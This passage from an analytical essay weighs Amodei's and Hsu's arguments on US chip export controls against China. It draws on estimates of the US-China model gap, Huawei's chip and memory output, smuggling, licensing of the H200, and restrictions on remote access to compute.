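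The controls could also make war less likely, for instance if weaker AI made China more cautious about Taiwan. Or they could make it much more likely, if Beijing came to believe that the US was about to gain a permanent advantage and decided to act first. The self-reinforcing lead that Amodei describes as a possibility would be worth more to Washington than a brief one, but it would also give Beijing more reason to act first.

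### Slowing down together

Hsu is fairly hopeful that the US and China could cooperate if AI became dangerous enough. He told Wang about a war game at the Tate Modern in London, in which he led the Chinese team and Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general, led the US team. Each turn represented about a year. When self-improving AI began to appear, the teams negotiated a slowdown and agreed to let each other's scientists inspect their labs.

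This game is limited evidence. The organisers were making a documentary and, as Hsu acknowledged, hoped for a cooperative ending, although he said professional war-game designers had tried to make it realistic. The players also had no real companies or governments to lose. Hsu called slowing down a collective action problem, like global warming, and noted that a lab in China or a data centre in the United Arab Emirates might keep going.

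A real slowdown would need China's government to take the danger seriously. After visiting Beijing and Shenzhen in 2026, Hsu told Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, that top Chinese researchers were "less AGI-pilled than we are", meaning less preoccupied with the prospect of human-level AI. But he thought the government, which is used to regulating companies, could restrain them fairly easily once its leaders felt the threat "deep down". Tallinn said the government's statements on AI sounded reasonable, but that he couldn't tell what was behind them.

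Chip controls could help with a slowdown, because a Chinese lab with fewer chips could do less damage by cheating. But they also give China a reason to refuse one, since a slowdown would preserve an American lead that the controls had helped to create. Hsu's case leaves out the claim that pressure makes cooperation harder. The Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response to Amodei's September plan is some evidence for that claim, although the ministry might have attacked any American plan in public.

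## What has happened since to models, chips and the controls

### The gap between the models

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities and computing power. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

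In May 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, though it was the best Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. The nine benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two of them used questions that CAISI considered uncontaminated, meaning that developers could not have trained on them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

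Other estimates from 2026 are lower. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That compares open and closed models rather than the two countries, but most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In October, DeepSeek researchers privately put the gap between the countries at three to six months, according to an article in The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

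Some of this spread comes from how people measure the gap. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in May, and American models scored 148 the previous August and 152 the previous December. The gap is nine months counting from August and five counting from December. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 in October, which gives a gap of seven months.

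The gap can look very small when measured in scores instead of dates. Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. A 2.7% difference can still take months to close, and scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum, even if their abilities differ.

Chinese models look even better when measured by usage. When V4 came out, DeepSeek's share of the text passing through Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that lets developers switch between models, rose from under 1% to 17%. That put it ahead of OpenAI, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*. But these developers choose partly on price, and the figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI. CAISI also found that V4 cost anywhere from 53% less to 41% more than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, far short of the thirtyfold saving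 that impressed Hsu in 2025.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. American labs use new models internally first, and those models matter most for Amodei's idea that AI will speed up AI research. If American labs hold their models back longer than Chinese labs, the real gap is wider than the benchmarks show.

In April 2025 Hsu estimated that Chinese models were "six months or less" behind American ones. That has held up fairly well, although his earlier view that there was "kind of no gap" has not. Amodei was right that the US would stay ahead, but he had put DeepSeek's V3 seven to ten months behind, and the gap doesn't seem to have grown since. The evidence moderately favours Hsu on the size of the gap. It gives much weaker support to the idea that chips don't matter, because Chinese labs stayed close partly by using American chips and the outputs of American models.

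### How much compute China has

Huawei fell well short of the 1.5 million AI chips that TP Huang thought it could sell in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it made about 800,000, and expects it to reach 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei trails Nvidia by much more in compute than in number of chips, because each Ascend chip is weaker. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same arithmetic.

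| Epoch AI's estimate | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output for 2026 is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the top of Epoch's range. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the ratio at roughly 25 to one. The real gap may be larger, since Nvidia's software lets customers use more of each chip's theoretical speed. But Huawei isn't China's only chip designer, so its output understates China's total.

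The main shortage is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch thinks that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 will use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or had smuggled in. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huang may have been right that CXMT's newer memory was good enough to build the stacks, but CXMT was making very few of them at the start of 2026.

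Processors were a smaller problem. SemiAnalysis had earlier forecast that SMIC could make enough of them for tens of millions of Ascend chips a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But they are slow. SMIC can't buy the EUV machines used by TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, and it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

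Satellite images give a separate check on how much of this hardware Huawei has put to work. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. They worked like this:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs, and estimated how much heat the units could remove. That gave 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings.
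2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapour and moving fans, and judged that three of the buildings were running.
3. They inferred which chips were inside from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. This came to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. They converted these to about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The result is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world and has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nobody saw the chips, so the third step is largely an assumption, and the 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs in total by the end of March 2026. At their conversion rate, that is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, still less than Colossus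 2 alone.

Chinese companies also rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026, according to a South China Morning Post story reported in Russian by ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is more compute than Huawei will produce this year. The same story predicted 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out in October, before Washington restricted these rentals.

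### Running models and training them

Chinese chips have done much better at inference than at training. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited about a quarter of a second for a response to begin, then received 138 tokens (word fragments) a second. DeepSeek chose the sample, and most of the input was already cached, which makes the work easier. Even so, this is a commercial service running on Chinese hardware, as Hsu predicted.

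The evidence on training is less complete. Huawei said its chips had a role in training DeepSeek V4, but Quartz (2026) noted that outsiders don't know how large that role was. Tom's Hardware reported that a team led by Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training DeepSeek's largest model, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour. That is a small cluster, and post-training usually takes less compute than the initial training.

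Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that Baidu trained a vision-language model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is plausible. These cases suggest that companies can train models on Chinese chips, which Epoch AI never thought was impossible. Epoch expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips while they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and to face higher costs when they couldn't.

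This preference seems strong, judging by the best Chinese models. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which Hsu's guest called a second DeepSeek moment. According to the account Parekh summarises, rented Nvidia chips outside China were vital to the model. It is hard to see why Moonshot would have rented chips abroad if Ascend chips had no meaningful disadvantage.

This may change soon. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei's software is already mature, and they expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", so better software won't solve the supply problem.

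The evidence strongly favours Amodei on the amount of compute. Huang's forecast was about a year too early, and Huawei will reach the level he predicted only with a great deal of foreign memory. Hsu was right that Chinese chips work for inference and may yet be right about training. His claim that any disadvantage would not be decisive is harder to judge, because the leading Chinese labs haven't had to depend on Chinese chips alone.

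### The controls in practice

Amodei argued for "well-enforced" controls, but Washington kept loosening and tightening the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale to China, as Amodei had wanted. In July the administration reversed this decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The administration had also scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent computing power.

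In January 2026 Washington went further and began licensing sales of the much stronger H200, case by case and with a 25% tariff. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

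By then Beijing was the bigger obstacle. It had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the Chinese government was holding up roughly two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. Amodei assumed that only export controls could stop China from getting millions of chips, and didn't consider that China might block the chips itself.

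Hsu argues that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers, and ByteDance has booked half of the Ascend 950 production line, according to China AI Dispatch. But Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese chips while Washington was offering them better ones. It did so either because the controls had already convinced it that American supply was unreliable, as Hsu would say, or because it wanted its own industry regardless. In both cases, selling China more Nvidia chips now probably wouldn't end that protection.

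The opposite risk is that large sales would have made up for the shortfall in China's own production. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That fits Epoch's figures, so the decision to license the H200 could have mattered more than anything Huawei did.

Smuggling has turned out to be larger than Amodei expected. He thought a million chips might be hard to smuggle. SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026) on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. The conversion is rough, this is one firm's estimate, and some of the chips may have been legal when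 they shipped. But 1.5 gigawatts is more than five times the power capacity that Cottier and Bye found at Horinger.

One suspected route ran through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went on to another country, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The US Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against the company, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A government that delays enforcement for the sake of diplomacy isn't carrying out the policy Amodei described.

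In November 2026 the US restricted Chinese users' remote access to advanced chips. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences to host these chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off access. Overseas data centres must also identify the Chinese companies that use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that without such a requirement the US government can't know how China is using compute or how companies are evading the existing rules. Parekh reports that Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

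All this makes it very hard to say whether the controls "worked". Chips can stay in use for years, so a lab may train a model under one set of rules on hardware it bought under another, as DeepSeek did with its H800s. The small gap between American and Chinese models could mean that chips matter less than Amodei thought, or that Chinese labs got enough chips anyway. And no one can observe what China would have built without controls. But Huawei's memory shortage and Moonshot's need to rent computing power abroad suggest that the restrictions have hindered China considerably.

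A better test may come in 2027, if the remote-access rule survives. The incoming Democratic Congress looks likely to tighten the controls, while the White House wants stable relations with Beijing, according to *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). But American labs have also been cracking down on distillation since September, and the DeepSeek researchers thought that stopping distillation completely could by itself widen the gap to nine months. If the gap grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to chips.

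So far, the evidence favours Hsu on the controls as Washington has applied them, because they have not given the US a large lead over China. It slightly favours Amodei on what stricter controls could do, though nobody has tried them for long enough to know.

### The 2026–2027 window

As of December 2026, the very powerful AI that Amodei expected in 2026 or 2027 has not arrived, but his forecast has a year left to run. His prediction about hardware looks good, since Colossus 2 alone has the compute of about a million H100s. AI's abilities are uneven. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's index, AI beat human baselines in some science and coding tests, while robots succeeded at only 12% of real-world tasks. Models have improved since the index came out in April. The speed-up in AI research that Amodei reported in September favours his dates over Hsu's five to ten years, though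 Amodei has an interest in reporting it.

If Amodei's dates are right, China's chips will be late. Epoch expects Huawei to produce a few percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and to remain well behind in 2030, when the first Ascend chip with stacked processor layers is due. Even the earliest date in Hsu's range, 2031, comes shortly after the period when Epoch expects American chips to be far ahead.

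Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects the idea that a short window like this will be decisive. He makes the objection in issue 360 of ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese writing about AI. It fits his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, where he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, take decades to change the balance of power. In his theory, the country that gains most is the one that spreads them through its whole economy, even if another country leads in invention. Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, for example, but the US put computers to wider use and stayed ahead.

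China's leaders seem to think similarly. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that their goal was to put AI to use rather than achieve human-level AI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). That would help explain why Beijing could leave 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong, since a government that expected the contest to be over by 2027 would surely have let them in.

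Amodei's best answer to Ding is that AI, unlike electricity, may help to build better versions of itself. The historical cases can't settle whether a short lead would grow in that way. Chips still matter under Ding's theory, because spreading AI through an economy takes a great deal of inference, and China would also need far more chips for that than Huawei can make today. But the theory does suggest judging the controls over decades, and Chinese manufacturers could catch up in that time.

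The evidence modestly favours Amodei on the date. There is no direct evidence yet on whether reaching powerful AI first would bring a lasting advantage, but the history Ding draws on counts against Amodei's view that it would.
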